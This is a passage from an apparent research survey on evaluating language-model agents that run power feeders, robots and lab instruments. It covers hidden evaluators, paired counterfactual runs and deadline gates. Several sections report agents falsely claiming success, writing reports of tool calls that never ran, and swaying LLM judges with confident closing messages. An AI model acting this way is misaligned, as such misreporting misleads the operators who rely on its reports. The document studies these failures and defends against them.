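The robot stored these reports in a memory that it could search before later tasks, so a false report could lead it to repeat a method that had failed. Shaji and colleagues suspect that this is why Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at the swap as its memories accumulated. The percentages are weak evidence about other households or current models, because the objects started in the same places every time and all four models date from 2025.

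False reports of success are still common with much newer models. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 30 manipulation tasks, such as finding a fake coin with a balance and inserting a graphics card. An episode continues after the robot reaches the goal, so the agent has to decide when it has finished. A separate program scores the recorded motion and withholds the result from the agent. The agents frequently declared success even when the failure was visible.

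An operator who reads "task complete" needs to know what share of such claims are false. Suppose an agent succeeds in 64 of 100 episodes and claims completion in all 64, but also in 30 of the 36 failures. Then 30 of its 94 claims, or 32%, are false. If it succeeded in 95 episodes and claimed completion in all of them and in four of the five failures, only 4% of its claims would be false. Completion claims are therefore more likely to be true as the robot gets better at its tasks, even if the agent is no better at noticing failure.

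Checking the actual state before reporting can make an agent's final report more accurate. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared 144 matched pairs of agent runs, with and without a check that the requested change had happened. The check reduced incorrect final claims by about 28 percentage points. All of the reduction came from the Qwen and DeepSeek models, because the GPT model's claims were already cautious.

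### Language models as judges

A common alternative to self-report is to have another language model read a transcript of the run and judge whether it succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested how well such judges detect false success, in which an agent says it has finished a task but the system's state shows otherwise. Most of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. These tasks are digital, so the correct outcome is usually a change in a database.

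In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, they did so in 3%. This suggests that an independent check discourages false claims, but the telecom tasks produced only 15 such claims and differ from the others in other ways.

Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Across five judge models, each tested with several prompts, the best score on tau2-bench was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. Giving judges the full task specification didn't raise this maximum.

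The judges gave too much weight to confident wording. Whatever had happened, they scored runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended with an admission of failure.

A simple classifier based on which words and word pairs occur reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Staff who reviewed the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The classifier also needs labelled examples from similar tasks, and someone has to check the real state to label them.

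The judges included GPT-4o and others that are now old, so 0.65 isn't an upper limit for current models. But even an excellent judge is limited by what the transcript contains. A transcript may record that the requests went out and most customers agreed, without showing that the voltage at the far end of the branch is still 0.94 pu.

### Tool calls that never ran

Sometimes a report describes work that never took place. In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that analyses data at the Advanced Photon Source, a US facility that produces intense X-rays. When they asked language models to compare two detector calibrations, the models sometimes returned a complete report on commands that had never run. The report included a table of results, file sizes and a statement that the checksums matched, though the files didn't exist.

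Part of the problem is the gateway between the model and its tools, which can drop a tool call without any error message. The model then writes as though it had received a result. APEXA therefore includes a guard in ordinary code. If a response contains a tool call but no tool ran in that turn, the guard blocks the answer and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, the system reports that nothing ran.

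The developers handle motor safety the same way, using code to check each movement before sending the command. In 200 adversarial trials on a simulated controller, no unsafe commands got past the check, compared with 15 when the rules were only in the prompt. The zero follows from the design, much like the mode agreement of 1.0 on the feeder, so the 15 is more informative.

Proof that a tool ran is still weak evidence that its result is right. Tripathi and colleagues give the example of a program that fits a crystal structure to data, starting from a structure the agent selects. If the program can find only solutions near its starting point, it may report success and return almost the same values it was given. Running the fit from several starting points would reveal the problem, because the results would change with the starting values.

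Their detector calibrations have better support. Calibrations with two chemically different reference materials gave detector distances of about 900 mm that agreed to within 0.03 mm. The system also rejected two calibrations with physically impossible geometry.

### A hidden evaluator for power grids

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) combines a log of tool calls with a hidden evaluator. The agent has to find the pairs of simultaneous line failures that would overload a test grid most severely. The grid has 46 candidate lines, which make 1,035 possible pairs, but the agent may run the exact calculation on only 80 pairs. It then submits the 20 pairs it considers worst, and the evaluator compares them with the results for all 1,035.

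The log makes it possible to distinguish what the agent found from what it reported. These are average shares of the 20 worst pairs:

| Agent | Calculated | Calculated and submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: check heavily loaded lines first | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Command-R | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Random choice | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Command-R found some dangerous pairs but rarely submitted a report. GPT-5.5 followed the procedure perfectly, using all 80 calculations and submitting a report every time, but found only about six of the 20 worst pairs, compared with about ten for the simple rule. None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads, although they had a tool for adjusting the generators.

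The benchmark also defines a measure that penalises an agent for treating a dangerous state as safe:

false-safe rate = dangerous pairs missing from the validated submissions ÷ all dangerous pairs

The false-safe rate is the share of dangerous pairs that the agent misses, either by leaving them out or by submitting them without having run the calculation. Focusing on missed pairs is sensible, since overlooking a dangerous failure is usually worse than investigating a harmless one. But the rate doesn't suit the first version of the test, which counts 52 pairs as dangerous and lets the agent submit only 20. Even a perfect agent would miss 32 of the 52, a false-safe rate of 62%. Mylonas and colleagues don't report the rate for their agents. Asking the agent to label each pair safe or dangerous after running the calculation would measure false reassurance more directly.

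The evaluator's answers are hidden, but it and the agent both use DC power flow, a simplified calculation of the physics. This version of the test also has no voltage limits. If a double failure caused the voltage to collapse while every line stayed within its capacity, both would rate it as harmless.

### When the planner and the evaluator share a model

Search mode on the feeder has a similar problem, because the same power-flow model is used to choose schedules and to score them. If an error in the model makes a schedule look better than it is, that schedule is more likely to be chosen and also gets a better score. De Curtò and de Zarzà's experiment with forecast noise doesn't address this, because it changes the forecasts but not the power-flow equations.

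Some errors are probably too small to affect the ranking of the modes. If the load is spread evenly along each branch, a rough calculation suggests that the heat losses missing from the equations would lower the voltage at the far end by about 0.001 pu. If the model placed 20 voltage readings exactly on the floor of 0.95 pu, the true shortfall would total 0.02 pu and add 80 points to J. This is less than the 273 points by which search beat sequential mode.

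An error in the cable resistance could be more serious. If the real resistance were 20% higher than the model assumes, a far-end voltage predicted at 0.950 pu would be around 0.942 pu. Twenty such readings would add about 640 points. The other modes would do worse too, so search might still do best. An easy way to find out would be to rescore the finished schedules with a more detailed model and several resistances.

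Learned models of physics are riskier. A world model is a neural network that predicts the result of an action, and a planner can use it to choose the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on four simulated tasks, such as moving a robot arm or pushing an object. It searched near recorded actions for alternatives that the model rated as a better match for the recorded outcome. When these alternatives were carried out in the simulator, the results were on average further from that outcome.

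This finding is partly inevitable. Repeating the recorded action reproduces the recorded outcome, so an alternative can only match it or do worse, and a search will find some misleading alternatives in any imperfect model. The effect on planning is more convincing. When Wang and colleagues trained one of the models not to favour such alternatives, its success rate rose from 82.0% to 95.8% on a strict navigation test and from 66.2% to 72.4% on a strict cube-moving test.

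A language model that tried out its plans in a learned simulator could be misled in the same way as these planners, which aren't language models. Scoring the plans in that simulator would hide the problem, because the misleading plan scores best there.

Comparing evaluators can show how much a result depends on the choice of evaluator. *OccuBench* (2026) tests agents in workplaces that a language model simulates. Two of its simulators ranked 24 of 28 pairs of agents in the same order, and the four disagreements involved agents with similar scores. Another simulator was less reliable. Some agents that had acted correctly failed because of its errors, such as inventing rooms in an emergency department.

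Even an evaluator completely separate from the planner can have bugs. In Trashchenkov's benchmark, every agent failed the same task because of an error in the evaluator that its own consistency checks had missed. About half of the benchmark's evaluators use simplified models, and none yet runs a full power-system simulator, though the format lets engineers add one without changing the tasks.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering, recommends a series of evaluators that become more realistic and take more resources to run, ending with the real system. For the feeder, the linear model could rule out obviously bad schedules, a detailed power-flow model could test the rest, and meters on a real line could check the few that an operator decides to use.

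### States that no instrument reports

Meters can't directly measure every physical state that affects the outcome. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models operate a microscope that maps individual atoms with a very sharp metal tip. The sharpness of the images depends on how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which no instrument measures directly. Operators improve a bad tip by pressing it gently into the surface or applying a voltage pulse, then take another image to see whether that helped.

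The command log does not reliably show the physical result. In one run, the agent applied two pulses of 5 volts for one millisecond each. The first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it.

The agents could often cope with this uncertainty. In the first run without human help, an agent restored a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes. The researchers scored how clearly the atomic lattice stood out from the image background, and the score rose from 20.7 to 295.4. A human expert also checked the raw images instead of relying on the agent's report.

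Faults that the agents hadn't considered caused more trouble. When the motor that moves the tip to new areas jammed, the agent guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto glue. The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the drive voltage. The agent ordered another 6,000 steps, but surface defects in images from before and after showed that the tip had moved only about 6.5 nanometres. The agent eventually produced a good tip, so the final result could be good even when the agent's record of the tip's position was badly wrong.

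In another test, the researchers deliberately bent a tip without telling the agent. The agent first reported that it could see the lattice, but the operator rejected this report. The agent later recognised that something was wrong and stopped, but it never worked out that the tip was bent. The microscope's measurements may not have been enough to identify the cause, so this may not have been a failure of reasoning. A human operator who took over couldn't get a complete image either. A photograph through an ordinary optical microscope shows the bend clearly, but the agent didn't have one.

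The expert's check was therefore independent of the agent's report, but it used images from the same microscope. That is reasonable when the goal is a tip that produces good images. It would be less reasonable on a feeder with a single meter at the substation, which would measure the total import but miss a low voltage at the far end of a branch. A second meter at the far end would detect that low voltage much more reliably than better analysis of the substation data.

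### Who sets the weights

Someone has to choose how much weight each quantity in J gets, because even perfect measurements don't determine how much each one matters. A utility that faces fines for low voltage might give voltage a much higher weight, while one with an overloaded substation might give more weight to import.

When de Curtò and de Zarzà rescored finished runs with halved and doubled weights, the best mode rarely changed. One likely reason is that voltage contributes little to J. In the sequential runs without a fault, the shortfall of 0.0493 pu accounts for 197 of 1550 points, or 13%. Halving the voltage weight lowers the score to 1451, and doubling it raises the score to 1747. A utility whose weights differ from these by a factor of ten would learn little from this test, which changed them only by a factor of two.

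Rescoring also keeps the old plans, whereas search would choose different ones if it planned with the new weights. In this invented example, the search executor has two candidate schedules, and each one cuts the same amount of electricity as the sequential schedule:

| Schedule | kWh over the cap | Voltage shortfall (pu) | kWh curtailed | J at weight 4000 | J at weight 8000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
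| Search, candidate A | 100 | 0.020 | 400 | 280 | 360 |
| Search, candidate B | 170 | 0.005 | 400 | 290 | 310 |
| Sequential | 190 | 0.005 | 400 | 310 | 330 |

At the original weight, search picks candidate A and beats sequential mode, with a loss of 280 against 310. Rescoring that run at the higher weight makes sequential mode look better, with a loss of 330 against 360. But if search had planned with the higher weight, it would have picked candidate B and won, with a loss of 310 against 330. Rescoring can therefore make a mode look more sensitive to the weights than it is. It can also miss real changes, such as when the new weights would have led another mode to a much better plan. Measuring how sensitive a mode is to the weights requires running the executors again with the new weights.

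Publishing the separate physical quantities beside J would let readers apply their own priorities. Two days can have the same total for very different reasons:

| Quantity | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy over the cap (kWh) | 300 | 900 |
| Summed voltage shortfall (pu) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Electricity curtailed (kWh) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| J | 1600 | 1600 |

An operator worried about customers' equipment would prefer the second day, and one worried about the substation would prefer the first. A summed shortfall of 0.05 pu could come from one reading at 0.90 pu or from fifty readings at 0.949 pu, so the results should also include the lowest voltage and the number of readings below the floor.

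De Curtò and de Zarzà report both J and the voltage shortfall for the fault experiment. Their main comparison of the four modes gives J, regret, faithfulness and realisation, but no separate figures for import, voltage or curtailment. Search could therefore have achieved its lead in J with a voltage shortfall twice as large as sequential mode's, if its import and curtailment were low enough.

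## Paired counterfactual tests

An accurate score for a finished day doesn't show whether the planner chose a good mode, because another mode might have done better on the same day. In de Curtò and de Zarzà's first experiment (E1), the planner, Llama-3.3, chose freely on five simulated days and declared sequential mode every time. In the variant where code scores the four modes and the model can only adjust the scores, the result was hierarchical mode on all five days. The logs therefore contain no day in search mode, which turned out to be the best of the four.

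### What the logs leave out

Other models vary their choices more. De Curtò and de Zarzà gave five models the same 20 descriptions of the feeder, covering four levels of stress and five hours of the day, and asked each model three times per description. This produced 60 declarations per model. One way to measure how much a model varies its choice is normalised entropy:

spread = −(sum over modes of share × ln share) ÷ ln 4

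The spread is 0 if the model always declares the same mode and 1 if it declares all four equally often.

| Model | Modes declared | Spread | Response to stress on the feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 0 | None |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 0 | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 (sequential 96.7% of the time) | 0.11 | None detected |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 0.54 | Weak, possibly chance |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4 | 0.71 | More search under stress |

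MiniMax declared search in 11% of cases when the feeder was under no stress and in 67% when stress was high. If all 60 declarations are treated as independent, the p-value for its response to stress is 0.0023, or 0.034 after Holm's correction. But the declarations come from only 20 descriptions, and a more cautious test that allows for this gives 0.076. MiniMax probably responds to stress, but the evidence is moderate.

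A varied log isn't evidence of good judgement either. None of these declarations ran on the feeder, so nobody knows how they would have affected the voltage. Even if they had run, comparing days when a planner chose search with days when it chose sequential mode could be badly misleading.

Suppose a planner uses sequential mode on calm days and search on stressed days, and these are the values of J, where lower is better:

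| Day | Sequential | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 900 | 800 |
| Stressed | 2000 | 1700 |

Search is better on both days, but the planner used it only on the harder one. The log therefore contains only the 900 for sequential mode and the 1700 for search, which makes search look almost twice as bad.

### Forced-mode runs and regret

The remedy is to fix the mode in advance and run every mode on every day. Each of these forced-mode runs is a counterfactual test that shows what would have happened on that day under that mode. A simulator makes this possible because it can restart from the same morning four times, once for each mode.

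The cost of the planner's choice is then its regret. For a scenario q, such as one simulated day:

R(q) = J(ρ(q), q) − min over m of J(m, q)

ρ(q) is the mode the selector chose, and the second term is the lowest J that any mode m achieved in the same scenario. The mode with that lowest J is called the oracle because nobody could have known it for certain beforehand. In the example above, the planner's regret is 100 on the calm day and 0 on the stressed day.

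Regret measures how much worse the chosen option turns out than the best one, so it can improve by a different amount than the number of correct choices. In *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), language models chose between two ways of limiting a crash in a simulated market. The simulator ran both on every market, so the better choice was known. When the model Luna, a variant of GPT-5.6, could first experiment on a copy of the market, its correct choices rose only from 30 to 37 out of 48, but its average regret fell from 8.9 to 3.8. Its remaining mistakes were also smaller, averaging about 17 points of regret instead of 24. It is less clear whether the content of the experiments helped, because average regret was 6.5 when they returned results from an unrelated market, and the difference between 6.5 and 3.8 could be due to chance.

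Regret compares a choice only with the alternatives that someone ran. If all four modes leave the voltage at the far end of a branch at 0.93 pu, the best of them still has zero regret, so an operator also needs the physical outcome.

### Why pairing helps

Days differ in weather, demand and people's willingness to help, and these differences can drown out the effect of the mode. Running the modes on the same days removes much of this noise. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the scores of two alternatives and M is the number of pairs, the variance of the average difference is:

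Var(average difference) = (Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)) ÷ M

The covariance is positive when conditions that are bad for one alternative tend to be bad for the other, and zero when the runs are independent.

In this example, J has a standard deviation of 300 under both alternatives, and we run each with five seeds, the starting numbers that determine a simulation's random events. If the runs are independent, the variance of the difference in mean J is (90,000 + 90,000) ÷ 5 = 36,000, and its square root, the standard error, is about 190 points.

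Now suppose the two alternatives run on the same days and their scores have a correlation of 0.9. The covariance is 0.9 × 300 × 300 = 81,000, so the variance is (180,000 − 162,000) ÷ 5 = 3,600 and the standard error is 60. Independent runs would need 50 seeds per alternative to be equally precise.

With five seeds, the 95% margin of error is about 167 points for the paired runs and 437 for the independent ones. A true difference of 300 points would probably be detectable in the paired comparison but not in the independent one.

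The feeder study achieved similar precision. The average J was 376 points higher when the scoring code picked the mode than when Llama set the whole policy. The paired t-statistic was 5.5, which implies a standard error of about 68. However, Holm's correction raises the p-value from 0.0053 to 0.069.

### Why the same seed is not enough

Pairing works best when the alternatives also face the same chance events, a technique called common random numbers. The usual method is to start both simulations from the same seed. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why this often fails.

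An ordinary random number generator turns a seed into a fixed list of numbers, and the program takes the next number whenever it needs one. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, and a customer complies if their number is below 0.5. One plan contacts customers 1, 2 and 3. Customer 2 gets 0.35 and complies, while customer 3 gets 0.81 and refuses. Another plan skips customer 1, so customer 2 gets 0.62 and refuses, while customer 3 gets 0.35 and complies. Both answers change even though the customers and the requests made to them are the same.

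Buffalo and colleagues use a placebo vaccine in a simulated epidemic to illustrate the problem. The vaccine has no effect, but the program still draws a random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine protected them. These extra draws shift all the later ones, so people have different incubation periods and contacts than in the run without the vaccine, and the epidemic can take a different course.

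Each simulation is still valid by itself, and averages over many seeds are still correct. The shifted numbers mainly affect the comparison between two runs with the same seed. They weaken the covariance between their results and can make it negative. If it is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

The solution is to tie each number to an event instead of its place in a list:

number for an event = g(seed, identity of the event)

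The function g turns its inputs into a number that behaves as if it were random, but the same inputs always give the same number. On the feeder, the identity could be "customer 2, hour 17, compliance". Customer 2 then gets the same number in hour 17 whether or not the plan contacted customer 1. Lu and colleagues generate the chance events in their simulated market the same way.

Keyed numbers also make individual responses comparable. If a customer's number is 0.62 and a better message raises the probability of complying from 0.55 to 0.65, the customer switches from refusing to complying. Because the number stays fixed, raising the probability can never make a customer who would have complied refuse.

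Someone still has to decide what counts as the same event. If the key leaves out the hour, a customer has the same luck all day. If it includes something the plan affects, such as the number of earlier refusals, the original problem returns. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who sees one nurse in one run and a different nurse in the other. The chance of infection could be tied to the appointment or to the particular patient and nurse, and software can't determine which assumption is right.

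The placebo step, which should have no effect, also tests whether paired runs use the same random numbers for the same events. If adding it changes the results, the random numbers are misaligned. Identical results are reassuring but don't prove that every event is keyed correctly.

### What stayed the same on the feeder

In the forced-mode comparisons, de Curtò and de Zarzà held these things fixed across the four modes:

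- the feeder, the customers, and each day's demand and solar output
- the forecast available to the executor
- the objective J
- the starting rule for whom to target, the theme of the message, and the intensity of requests for a given level of stress
- the random numbers for customers' responses, which depend only on the seed, the hour and the customer's position on the feeder

Forecast errors, planning and customers' responses each had their own stream of random numbers, so an extra draw in one couldn't change the numbers used in the others. The program also stored the language model's answers and reused them whenever it sent exactly the same prompt. Otherwise, the model could have written different messages in two identical situations. The researchers didn't keep the stored answers, so anyone who repeats the study may get slightly different messages.

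Some conditions should be allowed to differ between modes. If one mode contacts a household three times in an afternoon and the household tires of it, that fatigue is part of the mode's effect, and holding it fixed would leave that harm out of the comparison.

The starting rule for targets and intensity does not constrain the executors equally, because the search executor can move away from the starting settings. Some of its advantage may come from this freedom rather than from comparing whole plans. A sequential executor that could also adjust its targets would make a fairer comparison.

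### The five-seed comparison

In experiment E2, de Curtò and de Zarzà ran all four forced modes and both ways of choosing a mode on the same five seeds:

| Who chose the mode | Mode that ran | Average J | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters | Search | 1277 | 0 |
| Experimenters | Sequential | 1550 | 272 |
| Experimenters | Predefined | 1571 | 294 |
| Experimenters | Hierarchical | 2388 | 1111 |
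| Llama, with its own settings | Sequential | 2012 | 734 |
| Scoring code, adjusted by Llama | Hierarchical | 2388 | 1111 |

Search had the lowest J on every seed. Llama's average regret was 734 points, of which 272 came from choosing sequential mode instead of search and 462 from its settings within that mode.

The scoring code did even worse, because it always led to the mode with the highest J. Llama could have adjusted the scores but didn't change the outcome. Among the other models tested in this role, DeepSeek left the scores unchanged in 39 of 40 calls. A system that appears to combine code and a language model may therefore in practice follow only the code.

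The sequential and predefined modes differ by only 21 points. If the standard error for this pair is near 60, the comparison can't show which mode is better. Revising the plan during the day therefore brought little or no measurable benefit on these days.

Five wins out of five are good evidence that search suits this set-up, but other modes could still be better on many such days. If search were the best mode on only 55% of them, it would still win five times in a row about 5% of the time. Other modes sometimes win when conditions are more varied. The poor result for hierarchical mode comes from only one program, which divides the work by branch and segment, and a better-designed one might rank higher.

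### Forced dispatch and extra attempts

Oota and colleagues used the same idea, which they call forced dispatch, on household, web and software tasks. They ran every mode on every task and calculated three quantities:

success of a mode = tasks that the mode solves ÷ all tasks

oracle success = tasks that at least one mode solves ÷ all tasks

headroom = oracle success − success of the best single mode

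Headroom is meant to measure how much an agent could gain by picking the right mode for each task instead of always using the same one. It ranged from about 3 to 24 percentage points. The best single mode also varied. For example, on the household tasks in ALFWorld, it was search mode for DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 but hierarchical mode for Gemma-4.

However, headroom exaggerates the value of choosing, because the oracle gets four attempts at each task. If success is pure luck and each mode has an independent 60% chance of solving any task, at least one of the four will succeed on 97% of tasks. That gives a headroom of 37 points, even though choosing between the modes is pointless.

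Oota and colleagues therefore ran the best single mode three times and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded:

| Benchmark | Model | Best single mode | One attempt | Any of three attempts | Any of the four modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | Search | 91.8% | 97.8% | 95.3% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | Search | 79.6% | 94.0% | 92.5% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | Hierarchical | 60.0% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
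| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | Hierarchical | 44.2% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | Hierarchical | 33.0% | 44.9% | 44.5% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | Search | 58.0% | 74.4% | 73.6% |

Retrying the same mode worked about as well as trying different ones. Across all the comparisons of task success, the oracle's remaining lead was between −2.5 and +2.7 points. In one comparison based on individual steps, the lead was 6.2 points, but the repeated mode wasn't the best one by that measure. The control also slightly favors the oracle, which had four attempts to the repeated mode's three.

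This makes it doubtful that different tasks in these benchmarks need different modes. The choice of mode can still matter, because always using the best mode could be much better than always using the worst, as with DeepSeek-V4's search and predefined plans on the household tasks.

The models showed no sign of matching modes to tasks. To test this, Oota and colleagues kept each model's overall mix of declarations but shuffled them among the tasks. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 solved 72.1% of tasks with its own declarations, compared with 74.5% expected after shuffling. Across all models and benchmarks, the models' own declarations did between 2.5 points worse and 0.9 points better than shuffled ones, and every difference was compatible with chance. Anyone deploying such an agent would do better to measure which mode works best overall and set that mode in code.

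Luck is less of a concern in the feeder study because all four modes face the same keyed numbers, so the best mode can't win merely because its customers happened to be more cooperative that day. One plan can still be luckier than another, for instance if the customers it contacts happen to have low numbers, so five seeds may overstate a mode's advantage.

### When neither planner can make a difference

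Paired tests can also produce perfect agreement that means very little. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compared Llama-3 with a scripted planner on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red block and put it in a marked zone. The scripted planner calculated the same kind of movements from the block's true position. Each pair of runs had the same starting positions, physics and injected faults.

Over all 75 pairs, the scripted planner succeeded 64% of the time and Llama-3 44%. The entire gap came from 15 pairs in which the fault corrupted the planner's text output. Llama-3 failed all 15, while the scripted planner, which doesn't produce text, succeeded in all of them. In the other 60 pairs, both planners succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the other 27. Joy concludes that the language model has "zero intrinsic reasoning deficit" under physical faults.

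The separate conditions show why the results matched so well:

| Condition | Pairs | Both succeeded | Both failed | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 0 | An easy task with nothing going wrong |
| Outdated block position | 15 | 15 | 0 | The error of 2.5 cm was within the gripper's tolerance |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 9 | A random draw that both planners shared |
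| Targets moved out of reach | 15 | 0 | 15 | Code moved the targets after planning |
| Outdated position and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 3 | A random draw that both planners shared |

Neither planner could realistically have avoided the 27 failures. Both produced their plans before the block slipped, could not retry, and had no information that code would move their targets. Even a large difference in their reasoning would not show up in these runs.

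The 33 successes show that Llama-3 can plan a very simple movement, since it could have produced a bad plan and didn't. If they were independent tests, they would also make a failure rate above about 9% unlikely. But the task was always the same, and the model's settings made it give the same answer to the same prompt, so many of the plans were probably near copies.

Joy used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which one planner succeeded and the other failed. None of the 60 pairs had that result, so the test adds no information, and its p-value of 1.00 is not strong evidence that the planners are equal.

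The planners differed when the outcome was measured more finely. With the targets moved a medium distance, the block ended 31.8 cm from the centre of the zone under Llama-3 and 22.5 cm under the scripted planner. Llama-3's runs also broke the safety limits at the low and medium settings, while the scripted planner's did so only at the highest. At that setting, though, Llama-3's block ended slightly closer to the zone. The distance was exactly the same in all five runs at each setting, so these are single observations, not trends. They still show that planners with equal success rates had different physical outcomes. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also describes how pass-or-fail scoring misses such differences.

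Joy's more modest point is sound: without the scripted planner, one might have blamed the language model for dropped blocks that no planner could have saved. To test reasoning, the experiment would need tasks that only a good plan can solve, such as those that require moving another block out of the way first. It would also be useful to add a deliberately bad planner, because if it scored as well as the others, the tasks would be too easy or too hard to tell planners apart.

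### Pairing on real equipment

The paired runs on the feeder use simulated people, whose compliance follows formulas that nobody has calibrated against real households. Common random numbers make the comparison more precise, as would more seeds, but neither makes the formulas more accurate.

On real equipment, engineers cannot repeat the random variation in a trial. They can put a block back where it was, but they cannot reproduce the exact friction, lighting and motor temperature of the previous attempt. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends matching the starting states, mixing or randomising the order of trials, and keeping the operator unaware of which system is running.

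Success rates depend on which starting states are tested, because failures can cluster in some of them. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned robot controller that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures in a quarter of the starting states. It therefore failed about half the time in that quarter and about 1% of the time elsewhere. If those difficult states made up 35% of the test instead of 25%, the same controller's success rate would drop to about 81%. Ankile and colleagues keep such differences out of their comparisons by giving every method the same starting states.

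The order of trials matters because equipment and people change during the day. If one planner has all its trials in the morning and another in the afternoon, a worn gripper or a tired operator hurts only the second planner's results. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) ran every controller from one starting state, in random order, before moving on to the next state. This spreads gradual changes roughly evenly across the controllers. The operator also didn't know which controller was running.

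Restoring a starting state can be difficult even in a laboratory. The experiments in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) used reference photographs to put objects back in place. Five controllers each attempted each of 28 arrangements three times, for a total of 420 trials. The researchers dropped another five arrangements before scoring because they couldn't reproduce them reliably.

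Exact matching is even less practical across several laboratories. *RoboArena* (2025) has evaluators compare two controllers at a time, without knowing which is which, on tasks and scenes they choose, and combines many comparisons into a ranking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) reduces the number of trials with a statistical method that checks results as they come in and stops testing once the evidence is strong enough. The method needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods of this type.

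An electricity company could adapt these ideas by pairing days with similar forecasts and tossing a coin to decide which day gets which mode. But chance would still affect each day separately, so the scores would be less correlated than in a simulator. With a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.9, the earlier example would need 35 pairs, or 70 days of requests, to reach a standard error of 60 points. California ISO's report on summer 2024 covered only 20 high-load days. Customers' fatigue from the previous day's requests would also affect the next mode's score, so the company would need gaps between the days or separate groups of customers.

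## Feasibility checks and what passing them shows

Search had the lowest J on all five days of the paired comparison, but the best plan is no use if it is ready only after the peak hour has passed. A feasibility check tests, before or during execution, whether an action is physically possible, permitted and in time. Suppose a planner proposes asking a household to cut 5 kW at 5 p.m. An operator would want to know four things:

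- Is it possible? The household must be using at least 5 kW that it can do without.
- Is it permitted in the current state? The household may have opted out for the day, or already received as many requests as its contract allows.
- Will the decision come in time? A request that goes out at 5.40 misses most of the hour.
- Is it what the operator asked for? If the aim is to raise the voltage at the far end of a branch, a household beside the substation is a poor choice.

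An evaluator can answer the first three questions with code that uses a meter reading, a contract and a clock. The last question is harder because its answer depends on what the operator meant.

### Planning against a deadline

In experiment E4, de Curtò and de Zarzà set a deadline of 2, 4, 8 or 30 seconds for each planning event (each time the controller makes or revises a plan). They assumed each executor's planning time instead of measuring it. The scoring code, which Llama could adjust, again led to hierarchical mode. They ran each deadline with and without a gate, which is ordinary code that replaces a mode if it is too slow.

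| Deadline | Gate | Mode that ran | Late planning events per day | Total planning time | Average J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Off | Hierarchical | 9 | 51.03 s | not reported |
| 2 s | On | Sequential | 0 | 13.33 s | 1485 |
| 4 s | Off | Hierarchical | 9 | 51.03 s | not reported |
| 4 s | On | Search with two candidates | 0 | 2.75 s | 1258 |

At 8 and 30 seconds, hierarchical mode was fast enough and the gate changed nothing.

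Total planning time is a poor guide to whether a mode meets the deadline. Sequential mode took almost five times as long as the small search over the whole day, but it spread that time over many short revisions. The search apparently took its 2.75 seconds in a single run, exceeding the 2-second deadline.

The gate overrides the declared mode. If mode agreement compares the mode that ran with the original declaration, it is 0 in both gated runs, where every plan was on time, and 1.0 in the runs without the gate, where nine plans a day were late. Departing from the plan was the right result here, so a low agreement score would wrongly count against it.

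The low values of J with the gate are partly luck. Hierarchical mode had by far the worst J in the five-seed comparison (2388), so almost any replacement would have improved on it. With a deadline of 8 seconds or more, the gate kept hierarchical mode, and J was presumably much worse than under the tighter deadlines. If the scoring code had chosen a full search instead, the gate would have switched to sequential mode under a 2-second deadline, which would probably have raised J. The gate checks only the time, and de Curtò and de Zarzà don't claim that its replacements are the best available.

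### Choosing a mode in 144 scenarios

Experiment E7 tested whether a selector could learn which mode to use. De Curtò and de Zarzà combined four levels of stress on the feeder, three levels of forecast noise, two deadlines, two levels of customers' resistance to messages and three random seeds, and ran all four modes in each of the resulting 144 scenarios. Search was the best mode that met the deadline in 59 scenarios, predefined mode in 44 and sequential mode in 43, with two ties counted under both tied modes. Hierarchical mode was never the best.

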